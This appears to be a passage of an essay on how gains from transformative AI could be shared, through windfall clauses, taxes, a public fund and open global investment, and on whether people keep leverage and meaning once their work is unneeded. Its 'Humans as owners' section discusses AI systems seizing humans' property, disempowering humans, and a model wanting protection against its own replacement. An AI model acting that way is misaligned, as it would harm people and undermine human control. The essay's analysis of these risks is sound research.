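Either American fund would pay the architect the same amount as the bookkeeper in Ohio. But the new shares under Sanders's plan would halve the value of the architect's holdings in AI companies. If she had $200,000 in them, she would lose about $100,000 and gain $1,000 a year. Neither fund would pay the bookkeeper in Malawi anything.

### Shares for anyone who can buy them

Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, would leave the most advanced AI to companies open to investors from every country. Governments would set safety rules and could block dangerous products. They would promise not to nationalize the companies or single them out for punitive taxes, which rules out anything like Sanders's bill but not ordinary taxes on profits. Bostrom thought the situation in June 2025 was already fairly close to this model, so he wants governments to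 improve it and avoid moving away from it.

Shares would carry votes as well as profits. In one of his examples, a company issues three classes of shares, with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share. Anyone in the world could buy the first class. The others might be open only to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI, and the founders might get most of the shares with 1,000 votes. No single country could hold more than, say, 20% of the company.

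Bostrom wants to give powerful people everywhere a reason to protect the arrangement. A Chinese investor who owned part of an American AI company would lose money if someone sabotaged it, and an American politician with shares in it would have less reason to support seizing it. He also thinks companies and governments could adopt the arrangement quickly, because property law and stock markets already exist, whereas an international AI project might take years to negotiate.

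To defend the open investment model as fair, Bostrom compares it with an AI project that the US government owns on behalf of its citizens. He uses the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everybody owns the same amount and close to 1 when one person owns everything. Americans are 4.2% of the world's population, so if they own the whole project in equal parts, the coefficient is 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. Bostrom estimates the coefficient for share ownership worldwide at 0.90 to 0.92, so he concludes that open investment would be less unequal. Share ownership would also have a coefficient in that range if 8% to 10% of humanity owned everything in equal parts.

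His estimate for share ownership is rough and probably too low. He starts from a coefficient of 0.89 for all wealth worldwide and raises it slightly because financial assets are more concentrated. Growiec and colleagues cite figures for the United States that show a much larger difference, with a coefficient of 0.75 for wealth and more than 0.9 for shares. The gap between the coefficient and 1, which would mean complete inequality, is therefore at least 60% smaller for shares than for wealth. If the same were true worldwide, the coefficient for shares would be at least 0.956, practically the same as for the American project.

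Bostrom gives other reasons to expect open investment to spread the gains more widely. Many governments would tax the companies' profits and their shareholders' gains, and could spend the money on people who own no shares. If several companies competed, customers around the world would also get some of the benefit through lower prices. These advantages depend on how governments use the tax revenue and how strongly the companies compete, rather than on the exact coefficient.

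A single coefficient also doesn't show who gains and who loses. The bookkeeper in Ohio has nothing to invest, so she would own nothing under open investment, but the American project would give her the same stake as every other citizen. The bookkeeper in Malawi would own nothing under either plan. The architect would do best under open investment because she could buy as many shares as she could afford. Compared with the American project, open investment would most benefit investors outside the United States, including many people of moderate wealth with pensions or index funds.

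Bostrom accepts that poor people would have very little influence and calls this unfortunate, but argues that someone in a poor country would probably have even less influence over the realistic alternatives, an American government project or a privately held company. He adds that governments, charities, religious organizations and public wealth funds could buy shares for people too poor to invest, and let those people decide democratically how to use the votes.

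The suggestion could help if somebody paid for the shares. Buying $100 of shares for each of about 20 million Malawians would cost $2 billion, which nobody in an open market is obliged to provide. If those shares became 50 times as valuable and paid out 5% a year, each person would receive $250 a year. The buyer would have to act early, because once investors expect AI companies to become enormously profitable, share prices will already reflect that.

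Bostrom also mentions the argument that if AI made the world rich enough, one slightly generous owner could provide for everyone. But he recognizes that the world may never become that rich, and that people may want more than their neighbours however much they have.

### Sharing across borders

A national fund that served only Americans would leave out about 96% of humanity. O'Keefe and colleagues explain that some of those people may need help most, because poorer countries have often grown by offering cheap labour to manufacturers, and AI could end that means of growth before they become rich. The bookkeeper in Malawi could lose both her job and the economic growth that might have given her children better jobs.

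Sharing the payout from Sanders's fund equally with the whole world would cost each American most of their $1,000. A partial transfer might be easier to defend to voters. If Americans kept 90% of the payout and sent the rest to the poorest billion people, each American would receive about $900 and each recipient abroad about $35.

Foreign aid could also share the gains from AI, without a fund. Bostrom suggests that the United States could use it to share astronomical AI profits with everyone on Earth. Small payments to the poorest people could begin before then. At present, 0.5% of American output would come to about $21 a year for each person outside the United States.

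Growiec and colleagues cite an argument that if machines could do all labour, basic income would need a worldwide administration. They also warn that a country acting alone may drive capital away, so cooperation would help even governments that cared only about their own citizens. Bostrom doubts that the powerful would agree to a fully inclusive international project, but he is objecting to a body that would develop AI. A body that only collected and distributed money would have a much easier job, though rich countries would still have to agree to fund it.

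Voters in a donor country can end its aid, and the people who receive it have no vote there. The bookkeeper in Malawi would be in a stronger position if she owned shares or had a right to enforce a windfall contract in court, because neither would depend on an annual decision by foreign politicians. But somebody would first have to buy her the shares or persuade a company to sign the contract.

The table compares the proposals, using Sanders's bill as the example of a public fund.

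| | Windfall Clause | Taxes and cash transfers | Sanders's public fund | Open Global Investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What people receive | Grants or payments from part of very large profits | Cash, either fixed or tied to output or capital | Cash or public services worth up to 5% of the fund each year | Profits on the shares they buy |
| Whom it covers | Possibly everyone in the world; the contract would decide | Residents of the country that pays, unless countries cooperate | Americans | Anyone with money to invest, or with someone to invest for them |
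| When the claim begins | When a company's profits pass 0.1% of world output; large sums only above 1% | When a legislature passes the tax and the payment | After the companies hand over shares and Congress votes for a payout | On buying the shares |
| Who could cancel it | No company alone after signing, but none has to sign | Any later legislature | Congress, by repealing the law or not voting for payouts | The owner, by selling; a government, by seizing the shares |
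| Say over AI | Perhaps a say over how the money is spent | Only through ordinary elections | Votes and board seats, through commissioners | Votes in proportion to shares and their class |
| Bookkeeper in Ohio | Possibly a payment, perhaps long after she loses her job | A payment if Congress agrees | About $1,000 a year at first, if Congress pays it in cash | Nothing, unless someone invests for her |
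| Bookkeeper in Malawi | A payment if the scheme is worldwide | Little, unless richer countries contribute | Nothing | Nothing, unless someone invests for her |
| Architect | Lower profits on her shares | A net loss under a capital tax | The same payment, but half the value of her AI shares | The largest gain of the three |

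## Whether a stake is safe when its owners are not needed

Almost any stake that people receive could be cancelled. A legislature can repeal a tax, Congress can vote against a payout, and a government can seize shares. Today that would often harm whoever did it, because governments and companies need people to work, pay taxes and serve in armies, and people who feel cheated may stop cooperating. If machines met these needs instead, people might still have a stake, but they would lose one of their main ways of defending it.

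### How people could lose their leverage

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, argue that powerful organizations look after ordinary people because people bring in money as workers or taxpayers and can threaten an organization's hold on power by voting or revolting. A government that lives on income tax has a financial reason to build schools, because educated citizens earn more. If AI companies provided its revenue instead, that reason would disappear. Parents might still want a human teacher for their children, but the government would gain little by paying for one. Most rich countries are far from this position. In 2022, corporate taxes provided 11.5% of government revenue in the average OECD country.

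Competition between states could make the problem worse, since a country that taxed AI companies to give everyone an income might fall behind one that didn't. Drago and Laine take a historical parallel from *Anarchy as Architect* (McInnes and colleagues, 2024). Bronze weapons were very effective, but bronze was so scarce that only a small warrior elite had them, and it dominated everyone else. Iron later made it possible to arm much of the population, and power and wealth spread more widely. Armies of machines controlled by a few people would concentrate power, as bronze did.

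Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how people could lose influence over institutions even without a selfish ruler. People steer institutions explicitly, for example by voting or choosing what to buy. They also influence them implicitly, because institutions can't run without human work. A police officer can refuse an order, and a tax office relies on most people paying without resistance. South Korea and Taiwan had autocratic governments that invested in education because they needed skilled workers, and both countries became democracies about two generations later. If AI took over one job after another simply because it was cheaper or better, this implicit influence would shrink even if elections continued. Elected politicians might depend on AI systems to write and interpret laws.

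On this account, a stake paid by the state could make people more vulnerable. The bookkeeper in Ohio now pays taxes to a government that needs her money. If she lived on a public payment, she would depend on a government that no longer needed her taxes. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because people who have lost their influence over the economy depend even more on keeping their influence over the state.

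In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) sees the danger as coming from a human elite. European elites accepted democracy and redistribution in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries partly because they feared riots and strikes. AI could weaken both threats, since a strike would not stop machines from working and surveillance would make a revolt harder to organize. Carvalho cites research on local governments in China that bought facial-recognition systems after unrest and succeeded in reducing it.

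Carvalho adds that rich families might leave the market almost entirely. A family that owns a car factory pays taxes on its profits, its payroll and its purchases. If it converted the factory to make robots that grew its food and ran its household, few transactions would be left to tax. A stake that depended on those taxes would shrink even if no politician voted to cut it. A tax on land or robots would still apply to the family, provided the government was able and willing to collect it. He presents all this as a tail risk, meaning an unlikely but very bad outcome.

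These arguments may underestimate how people would react. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes the problem worse, and leave out conflict and organized resistance. People who expect to lose their influence may strike, protest or vote for restrictions while they still have it. This seems right, but many workers might be doing well, and see little reason to protest, during the last years in which a strike would still hurt anyone. In Korinek and Suh's example, wages were still close to their peak when machines could do 80% of tasks.

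### Governments that live on oil

Some governments, which political scientists call rentier states, already get much of their money from sources other than their people's work. If the argument about leverage is right, their citizens should have less influence over them.

Drago and Laine mention the Democratic Republic of Congo, which has over $24 trillion in untapped minerals and where an estimated 73.5% of people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. The country is a poor test of the argument, because minerals still in the ground bring in no revenue and decades of war and misrule would have kept it poor anyway.

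Comparisons of many countries are more informative, but their results conflict. Michael Ross, in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), found that countries that relied more heavily on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over much longer periods in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), and did not find that growing reliance on oil or minerals made them more autocratic. The results may differ partly because the effect depends on what a country was like beforehand. Drago and Laine report a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those that were already fairly democratic did not.

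Norway is the best-known example of a democracy managing an enormous windfall well. Its oil fund is worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 for each Norwegian. Autor and Kausik treat it as an exception among mineral-rich economies, which typically have low labour shares and poor records on democratic freedom. The economist Steinar Holden, whom Drago and Laine quote, points out that Norway already had a stable democracy, honest officials, working courts and a critical press when it found oil. This is encouraging for countries that have such institutions before transformative AI arrives. But oil provides only about 30% of the Norwegian government's revenue, so the government still needs its taxpayers, and Norway's success doesn't show that a democracy can survive without needing its citizens' work.

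Alaska comes closer to giving everyone a stake. It has no state income tax, and it has paid residents a dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016, after oil prices had fallen, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money for that year's dividend, and the state's supreme court upheld the veto in 2017. So a payment that nobody has to work for can last for decades, but voters can't always prevent a cut. We can't learn much from Alaska about whether democracy would survive, because Alaskans also belong to a much larger democracy that taxes their work and protects their rights.

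Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared two autocracies, Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Each had been under one autocrat since the 1970s and earned slightly over $8,000 per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, public services expanded quickly and child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained extremely poor.

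Neither ruler had much need of his people's taxes, so tax revenue can't explain the difference. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers share more of the money when they face a credible threat of revolt. That fits Carvalho's argument about fear better than the argument about returns on investment. If they are right, rulers would have less reason to share in a future where machines could put down any revolt. But Omanis benefited from a stake for about four decades with little say over their government.

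The comparison with AI is imperfect and could either understate or overstate the risk. Oil states still need soldiers, officials and engineers, and they have reason to develop other industries before the oil runs out. A government that relied on AI might need none of these people and have no similar reason to develop other industries. But many oil states had weak institutions when the oil money arrived, while several of the countries likely to host AI companies are established democracies.

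### Why voters protect pensioners

Pensioners hold political power without working. They keep their votes and property after they retire, and in most democracies they vote at higher rates than young adults. Politicians are often afraid to cut their pensions. This counts against any simple claim that people lose their rights once nobody needs their work.

But pensioners have allies whom a wholly unemployed population would lack. Workers expect to retire, and many have retired parents whom they would otherwise have to support. They also tend to think that pensioners have earned their money. Above all, the state still depends on the rest of the population, whose work and taxes keep the courts and elections running. The example of pensioners therefore shows only that a group can keep its stake when society still needs other people.

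Political power is not always enough either. Greek governments cut pensions repeatedly during the debt crisis that began around 2010, although Greek pensioners could vote. That danger should be smaller in a rich AI economy, because the government could find the money more easily, but whether it would still want to pay is a harder question.

A state might still want to protect people it does not need, for moral reasons. Drago and Laine list self-interest, growing wealth, and the moral and political changes of the Enlightenment among the reasons states came to treat people better. AI would make generosity easier to afford. Nobody has reliably separated the effects of these causes, so it is hard to say how much protection would remain if self-interest disappeared. They reinforced one another for so long that even people who sincerely believe in equal rights have rarely had to uphold them for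 a whole population with no bargaining power.

### A stake that grows while its share shrinks

People could also lose most of their influence without anyone breaking a promise. Suppose capital returns 30% a year and the economy grows at the same rate. A public fund that pays out half its return and reinvests the rest grows by only 15% a year. The table shows such a fund starting with $100,000 per person, assuming no inflation and a constant population.

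| Years from the start | Fund per person | Payout per person over the next year | Size of the economy, starting at 1 | Fund's share of the economy, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100,000 | $15,000 | 1 | 100% |
| 5 | $201,000 | $30,000 | 3.7 | 54% |
| 10 | $405,000 | $61,000 | 13.8 | 29% |
| 20 | $1.64 million | $245,000 | 190 | 9% |
| 40 | $26.8 million | $4 million | 36,000 | 0.7% |

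After 20 years the fund is about 16 times larger, but its share of the economy has fallen to about 9% of what it was. If *r* is the return, *g* is economic growth and *s* is the fraction of the return that the fund reinvests, its share is multiplied each year by (1 + *sr*)/(1 + *g*). When the return equals growth, the fund can keep its share only by reinvesting everything and paying people nothing. If the return were 40% and growth 30%, it could pay out a quarter of its return and keep its share. Hanson (2016), in *Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth*, says that returns have been higher than growth through most of history, but he expects asset values in a robot economy to double about as fast as the economy.

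For most consumption, a falling share doesn't matter. A payout of $245,000 buys far more food, medicine and travel than $15,000 did, however rich other investors have become. Econlib quotes Hanson's view that the "tiny fraction" of future beings who are not robots could keep a high average standard of living. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, where people remain well off, or even get richer, but have less and less effect on what the economy does.

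Land is different because nobody can make much more of it. Suppose its price rises as fast as the economy. A plot that cost $15,000 at the start, equal to one year's payout, would cost about $2.85 million after 20 years, or nearly 12 years' payouts. The architect already owns her house, so she could stay in it unless property taxes rose too much. The two bookkeepers might never be able to buy one.

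If the public fund and private investors each owned half of all capital, and the private investors reinvested everything, the fund's share would fall from 50% to about 8% in 20 years. The fund would then have much less voting power in companies, although the matching share issues in Sanders's bill would limit this loss. Citizens would still have one vote each in elections, but wealthier opponents could spend more on campaigns.

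Security may be the most serious case, because military strength is relative. A country that increases its defence spending 16-fold is not safer if a hostile neighbour increases its own 190-fold. The same would be true of any group that had to pay for its own protection.

A payment set at a fixed percentage of national output would avoid dilution, because 5% of output remains 5% however much people spend. But such a payment usually depends on a tax that a later legislature can repeal, while shareholders have property rights that are harder to take away. People who receive a stake may therefore have to choose between a payment that is easier to cancel and shares that gradually lose their influence.

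### Competitors who spend nothing on enjoyment

The fund loses ground because it spends money that other investors reinvest. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) worried that every being whose life we consider worthwhile could lose ground in the same way. He called them eudaemonic agents, meaning conscious beings that devote some of their time and resources to things they value for their own sake, such as love, humour, art, sport and raising children.

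He imagined a population of emulated minds that can buy mental abilities from one another. A mind hires an arithmetic module to do its accounts, and later hires others to handle language and make personal decisions. Minds that prefer to think for themselves, like people who grow their own vegetables, enjoy it but are less efficient, and over time the others outcompete them. Eventually there might be a rich, technologically advanced society in which nobody is conscious. In a milder scenario, the workers remain conscious but do only dull, repetitive work.

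Bostrom describes two ways eudaemonic agents could be outcompeted. They could lose their resources until they died out, or they could survive indefinitely, perhaps in the same numbers, while owning a shrinking share of the world's wealth. He regards even the second outcome as a disaster, because their competitors would use up matter and energy that could have supported worthwhile lives. His objection concerns the future as a whole, and the bookkeeper in Ohio might reasonably be content with that outcome if she had a good, secure income.

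He doubts that she could count on it, or that a free market would protect people like her. More powerful competitors might rob eudaemonic agents, either openly or by getting governments to pass unfair laws. The agents' descendants might not keep their values. Many people might want beings like themselves to exist in the distant future, but each would be tempted to let others pay for it.

A government could tax the ruthless competitors and subsidize everyone else, but this would slow its economy, and rival countries without such a policy would grow faster and eventually dominate. Bostrom concludes that only a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level, could control the process. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, a stable alliance of leading powers, or even a moral code that spread everywhere and included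 ways to enforce itself.

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi compares the danger to the rise of agriculture. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but farming supported larger populations, which tended to win fights over land. Nearly everyone eventually became a farmer, though few people would have chosen that future. Like Bostrom, Assadi thinks that world government or strong coordination among states could each prevent something similar. Assadi also suggests a third possibility, that defence could become much easier than attack. A country that could defend itself easily would not have to keep up with its rivals. Its share of the world's wealth would still fall, so easy defence would protect people from the first of Bostrom's outcomes but not the second.

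The danger also depends on how much it costs to look after people. Suppose two countries with equally large economies could each grow by 30% a year if they reinvested as much as possible, but one gives 10% of its output to its citizens every year. If that reduces its growth to 27%, its economy will be 63% as large as its rival's after 20 years and 10% as large after a century.

Now suppose it guarantees a fixed standard of living instead, which costs 10% of output in the first year. Within ten years the economy has grown so much that the guarantee costs less than 1% of output. If growth again falls in proportion to the cost, the country ends up 10% smaller than its rival and never falls further behind. A floor is therefore much easier to sustain in competition than a constant share, but it does not stop people's influence from shrinking.

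Bostrom claims only that nobody has good grounds for confidence that competition will lead somewhere desirable, not that his scenarios are likely. He also suggests that some eudaemonic agents might survive a conflict by joining the winning side early, if advanced minds could commit themselves permanently to an alliance. He acknowledges that his own remedy, a singleton, could become a permanent and oppressive global regime. People whose government cancels their stake today may be able to move to another country, which would be impossible under a world government.

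### Humans as owners

Hanson is more hopeful that people could live on what they own. When robots do almost all the work, people would get their income from assets such as shares, patents and real estate. But anyone without enough assets, insurance or charity could starve.

Hanson describes a world in which emulated brains, or "ems", do the work in a few crowded cities. Humans control most of the rest of the Earth and live comfortably on their investments in the em economy. The ems could easily buy the humans' land, but they don't want it enough to do so. Hanson compares the humans to today's pensioners, whom younger people rarely kill for their money.

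He thinks the main risk is instability. A typical em would think about a thousand times faster than a human, so em civilization might go through a few thousand years of history in a few calendar years, with all the wars and revolutions that could involve. But ems would also retire and live more slowly on their own savings. These retired ems would face dangers similar to those humans face, so they would have reason to help humans keep the peace.

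In a blog post quoted in Foresight Institute's *Prefer Law To Values*, Hanson compares choosing what robots to live with to choosing a country to retire in. A pensioner abroad mostly needs the locals to be law-abiding enough to respect her property, whether or not they share her values. She is safest if they follow the same laws in dealing with each other.

Others have developed this into an argument for giving AI systems property. Guive Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, calls secure property a "focal point", a rule that everyone can follow because everyone expects others to follow it. If AI systems took the property of humans who did no work, they would weaken the rule that protected their own. Salib and Goldstein (2026) use game theory models to reach a similar conclusion. They argue that current law would trap humans and AI systems in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side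 does best by disempowering the other. In their view, letting AI systems own property and make contracts would make conflict less likely.

The weakness of the focal-point argument is that a society can protect some owners and rob others. Colonial governments took land from indigenous peoples while keeping settlers' titles secure. AI systems could likewise agree to respect machines' property but not humans'. AXRP's podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026) discusses one possible answer, that AI systems might fear losing their own property next. A model that expected a better one to replace it would want a rule that protected owners who were no longer useful. That would help humans only as long as AI systems kept becoming obsolete and cared what happened to them afterwards.

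AI systems that owned property could also speed up the dilution of human stakes. They would need little apart from computers and electricity, so they could reinvest nearly everything they earned. Humans might then be safer from theft but see their share of the economy fall faster.

In his 2025 proposal for open global investment, Bostrom relies on property for a more practical reason. Property laws, norms and institutions are already well established, so they may be more reliable than a scheme invented specifically for AI. But he admits that enormously profitable AI companies would be tempting targets for seizure, especially if they employed few people and the public blamed them for unemployment. He intends the model mainly for the period before full superintelligence, after which governance may have to change fundamentally. In a preamble to the LessWrong version, he said he was offering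 it as an option to compare with others, not because he was highly convinced of it.

A stake held as ordinary shares under existing property rights is probably harder to take away than a promise of future government payments, at least while human judges, officials and soldiers still enforce the law. Pension funds and ordinary investors share interests with the owners of AI companies, and a court can protect a small shareholder whether or not anyone needs her work. Government payments have fewer defenders because they can be cut without threatening anyone else's property. If AI systems took over enforcing the law, the security of property would depend on those systems or the people who controlled them.

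Property rights protect only people who already have property. They would help the architect a great deal, but neither bookkeeper has anything worth protecting, and respect for ownership makes it harder to give them a stake. Sanders's bill would take half of each large AI company from its present shareholders, and its supporters would then have to persuade everyone that the public's half must never be taken away. A society could make such a transfer once and protect it afterwards, as many countries have done with land reform. This would be easier while the government still needed the work, taxes and vote of the bookkeeper in Ohio. The bookkeeper in Malawi has no vote in the countries where AI companies are based, and may never have had much leverage over them.

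## Whether income without a role is enough, and how roles could be kept open

Suppose the stake is safe, so the bookkeeper in Ohio receives $60,000 a year for life, but nobody will ever pay her to keep accounts again. In the example of the two schemes, a large enough grant made up for being left out, unless taking part had a value that money could not replace. Whether it does depends on what she lost with her job besides income.

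### What a job provides besides income

A job can support self-respect, a person's sense that what she does with her life is worth doing. It can also give her equal standing, because others deal with her as someone who does her part, and it can give her a purpose, because somebody needs the work. People can have one of these without the others. A well-paid butler has a purpose but lacks equal standing, because he has to defer to his employer. A retired judge may still be respected but have no work that anyone needs.

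John Rawls thought self-respect was perhaps the most important of the goods people need whatever their plans. In *A Theory of Justice* he described it as the conviction that one's plan of life is worth carrying out, together with confidence in one's ability to do it. A government can provide what he called the social bases of self-respect, such as equal rights, but not self-respect itself. He thought it was normally enough for a person to belong to some group (a choir, for example) whose members valued what she did.

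Rawls later put more weight on work. In *Political Liberalism* (1996), he wrote that citizens without security and the opportunity for meaningful work lose their self-respect and "their sense that they are members of society and not simply caught in it". He wanted society to act as employer of last resort. But Udell (2016) points out that Rawls never made this a principle of justice, because his theory assumed that citizens contribute to society in exchange for their income. He had little sympathy for people who would not contribute, and remarked that those who surf all day off Malibu "must find a way to support themselves" (quoted in the online collection For Work / Against Work).

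The remark about the surfer gives no reason to refuse the bookkeeper an income, because he could get a job and she could not. *Meaningful Work, Worthwhile Life, and Self-Respect* argues that Rawls's view leaves room for a basic income, since he did not assume that self-respect comes from wages alone. This argument fits the choir example better than the 1996 passage, unless "occupation" in that passage includes unpaid activities.

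Elizabeth Anderson's *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999) argues that equality is mainly a matter of how people relate to one another, and that in an equal society nobody has to grovel or put up with contempt. Anderson imagines a government board writing to people with few marketable talents to tell them that others don't want what they can produce, so the productive will share some of their bounty with them. The letter would be insulting even if the money were generous.

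So the reason a society gives for paying people can affect their standing. A dividend paid to every citizen as a part-owner, including the architect, does not imply that anyone is useless, whereas a payment that starts when an official certifies someone as unemployable is close to Anderson's letter in what it implies. But Anderson, who counted those who look after dependants as contributors, also thought people should be able to take part in production as equals. A dividend would not give them that opportunity, even if it carried no insult.

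### Paid work compared with equal cash

In the 1930s, researchers studied Marienthal, an Austrian town that had lost its factory. One woman, who missed more than the money, told them that "stuck here alone between one's own four walls, one isn't really alive". Such studies cannot easily show how much of the harm comes from losing the work itself, because people lose their pay at the same time, and people who are already unhappy may be more likely to lose their jobs.

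Hussam, Kelley and colleagues (2022), in *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, separated the effects of work from those of money in an experiment with 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh. They randomly assigned blocks of the camps to one of three groups for eight weeks. People in the cash group received about $5.30 a week for answering a short survey. People in the work group earned the same amount by recording their neighbours' activities, on average three days a week for about two and a half hours a day. A comparison group received 60 cents a week for the survey.

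Hussam and colleagues combined depression, stress, self-worth and four other measures into an index of well-being. Work raised the index by 0.21, and cash by 0.06, which was too little to distinguish from no effect, though life satisfaction rose significantly in both groups. The workers also reported fewer days of illness and did better on memory and arithmetic tests. Work reduced the severity of their depression by nearly as much as the difference between refugees who had lost a friend or relative in the violence in Myanmar and those who had not. After eight weeks, 69% of the workers were willing to work another week without pay, and about three-quarters of those would have done so even if offered $2.50 for an easier activity instead.

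Workers came to feel more valuable to their families, which may explain part of the benefit. Hussam and colleagues found little sign that having company or a sense of helping the community explained it. They had invented the job for the experiment, though they told workers that aid organizations needed the data. So a job apparently doesn't have to come from the market to do people good, at least if the workers believe somebody will use the results.

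The refugees' situation was extreme. The law barred them from formal jobs, only 11% had worked in the previous month, and 78% had symptoms of depression at the start. The work was also light and the employer lenient. Hussam and colleagues warn against assuming that other people or other jobs would show the same effects. In a 2021 version of the study, they reported that the benefits were concentrated among men.

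Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb (2011), in *Changing Identity*, used yearly German survey data to follow 696 long-term unemployed people into retirement, when their daily routines and incomes hardly changed but nobody expected them to have a job any more. Their average life satisfaction rose from 6.1 to 6.5 on a scale from 0 to 10, while the average for about 2,100 people who retired from jobs stayed at 7.2.

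Hetschko and colleagues think people are less satisfied when they fall short of what society expects of someone their age. Society expects working-age adults, but not pensioners, to have jobs. In a VoxEU article, the researchers concluded that the loss of identity from not meeting this expectation seems to be the major part of the long-term psychological harm of unemployment.

Retirement closed only about a third of the gap between the two groups, although the formerly unemployed retirees were also poorer and in worse health. The result is much clearer for men. Among people with no earlier spells of unemployment, men who retired from unemployment gained 0.41 points more than men who retired from a job, after adjustment for health, income and other differences. For women, the difference was only 0.03 points. Retirement was not randomly assigned, but in a later summary Hetschko and colleagues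 found an even larger gain among people who retired because of outside circumstances, which makes it more likely that retirement caused the gain.

The two studies suggest different remedies. If the refugees felt better because they had work to do, people need roles. If unemployed Germans felt worse because others expected them to have jobs, society could try to change the expectation.

A third study tested what people do with unearned money when they can still work. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) analysed a trial in which 1,000 Americans on low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years and 2,000 others received $50. According to the paper's January 2026 revision, the larger payment reduced labour market participation by 4.1 percentage points and work by one to two hours a week. Recipients mostly used the extra time for leisure.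 Their well-being was higher than the comparison group's in the first year but not afterwards.

OpenResearch, the organization behind the trial, reports in *Key Findings* that recipients valued work about 2% more than the comparison group did. One recipient told interviewers, "Working is better than having to depend on government stuff". But most recipients kept their jobs, and all of them knew that the payments would end, so the trial is weak evidence of how people would feel if they had a permanent income and nobody wanted their work.

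### When hardly anyone has a job

All three studies were done in societies where most people work or expect to. Hetschko and colleagues cite British research by the economist Andrew Clark, who found that the gap in well-being between employed and unemployed people was smaller in regions with higher unemployment. If joblessness is easier to bear when it is common, it might do much less damage once nearly everyone was out of work.

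The refugee camps suggest caution, because people there benefited a great deal from getting a job even though hardly anyone else had one. But they had also lost their homes and had little else to do, so their experience may be a poor guide to a rich society with good schools, sports clubs and public transport. German pensioners are also a poor guide, because most of them had years of work to look back on, unlike someone born after the last ordinary job disappeared.

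In Farsight's *Why We Shouldn’t Wish Work Away*, the philosopher Jean-Philippe Deranty argues that people need work partly because it binds communities together. At work, people often have to cooperate with others they would never have chosen as friends. Clubs are less effective at binding communities because people mostly join them with others who share their interests.

### Enhancement or a life of games

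Danaher (2019) argues in *Automation and Utopia* that paid work is bad for most people most of the time, even if they don't realize it, and that societies should hasten its end. He worries much more about automation in the rest of life, which he thinks could take away opportunities for achievement, make the world harder to understand, and turn people into "moral patients", who passively receive benefits instead of bringing about change.

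He compares two responses. In a "cyborg utopia", people would merge with technology to remain useful. In a "virtual utopia", they would stop trying to be useful and devote themselves to games and other projects they chose. A football match is virtual in his sense, even though nobody wears a headset, because the players invent the aim and the obstacles and little outside the game depends on who wins.

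Danaher prefers the virtual utopia. In a review of the book, Pitts explains that Danaher expects the cyborg route to preserve the worst features of employment and make people more dependent on machines, without improving their lives much in the near future. Existing enhancements are also limited, whereas people can play games without enhancement. Computers have beaten the best human chess players since the 1990s, and millions of people still enjoy chess.

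In the chapter *In Defence of the Post-Work Future*, Danaher accepts that a basic income might replace lost wages without replacing lost meaning, and defends a life of games as the answer. Games could provide a purpose, and a chess club could support self-respect in the way Rawls described. But games do less for equal standing, because if a few people ran the economy while everyone else played, the players could respect one another and still have no say in decisions that affected them. Pitts similarly objects that Danaher does not explain how to stop the owners of virtual worlds from exploiting the people in them.

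### Purpose without necessity

Machines could also make many unpaid activities unnecessary. Bostrom (2024), in *Deep Utopia*, imagines a "post-instrumental" world in which nobody needs human effort for any practical purpose. Hammerton (2024), in a review, distinguishes this from the end of paid work, which Bostrom calls "shallow redundancy". Bostrom expects people to cope with shallow redundancy by developing a culture of leisure. Under "deep redundancy", tiny robots could keep people fit while they slept, and brain editing could give them new skills without study. The magazine Arena describes one of the book's harder cases, in which a child would be better off with an AI nanny than with its parents. A parent's care counts as participation because others have reason to pay for it, and in that case they would no longer have that reason.

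Bostrom is still fairly optimistic. He suggests that intense pleasure and beauty might compensate for any loss of meaning, and that AI could set people engaging challenges, which he calls "artificial purpose". The philosopher Thaddeus Metz holds that a meaningful life must produce something of value, but Bostrom replies that it may be enough to love and appreciate what is good. Hammerton objects that Bostrom neither defends this theory against its rivals nor says how much pleasure would make up for a given loss of meaning.

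Some purposes would survive because they require a particular person. A girl who wants her mother at her school concert would not want a better-informed listener in her mother's place. Relationships like this could give the bookkeeper plenty of purpose, but not a role in the economy.

In *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, the economist Cowen (2026) thinks the shortage of purpose is a distant problem. He expects people to spend a long time rebuilding nearly every institution around AI, and to find this exhausting. He says the United States took 40 years to make good use of electricity, and he expects AI to take longer than a year or two but less than 40. If he is right, societies have some time to decide which roles they want to keep.

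### Jobs and offices that only people may hold

The most direct way to keep a role open is to forbid machines from filling it. Korinek and Suh found that reserving enough jobs could keep wages rising, but a wage does not show that the role is real. A role is real if something other people care about depends on how well the person performs it. A judge who has ten seconds to approve each AI verdict holds a token role, even if she legally makes the decision.

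Juries are a promising model. Jurors need no special talent, and their verdict settles the case. Similar panels could oversee a public wealth fund or approve new uses of AI. If each of 200 million adults served for two weeks a year, nearly 8 million would be serving at any time. Paying them $1,000 a week would cost $400 billion a year, a little over 1% of current American output.

Taxpayers would bear that cost, and some people would be harmed by mistakes that a machine would have avoided. If human surgeons lost 20 patients in every thousand and machines lost 10, reserving surgery for people would cause 10 additional deaths per thousand patients. Reserved roles are therefore easier to defend where people disagree about aims, as they do in politics, than where everyone wants the same result and machines are better at achieving it.

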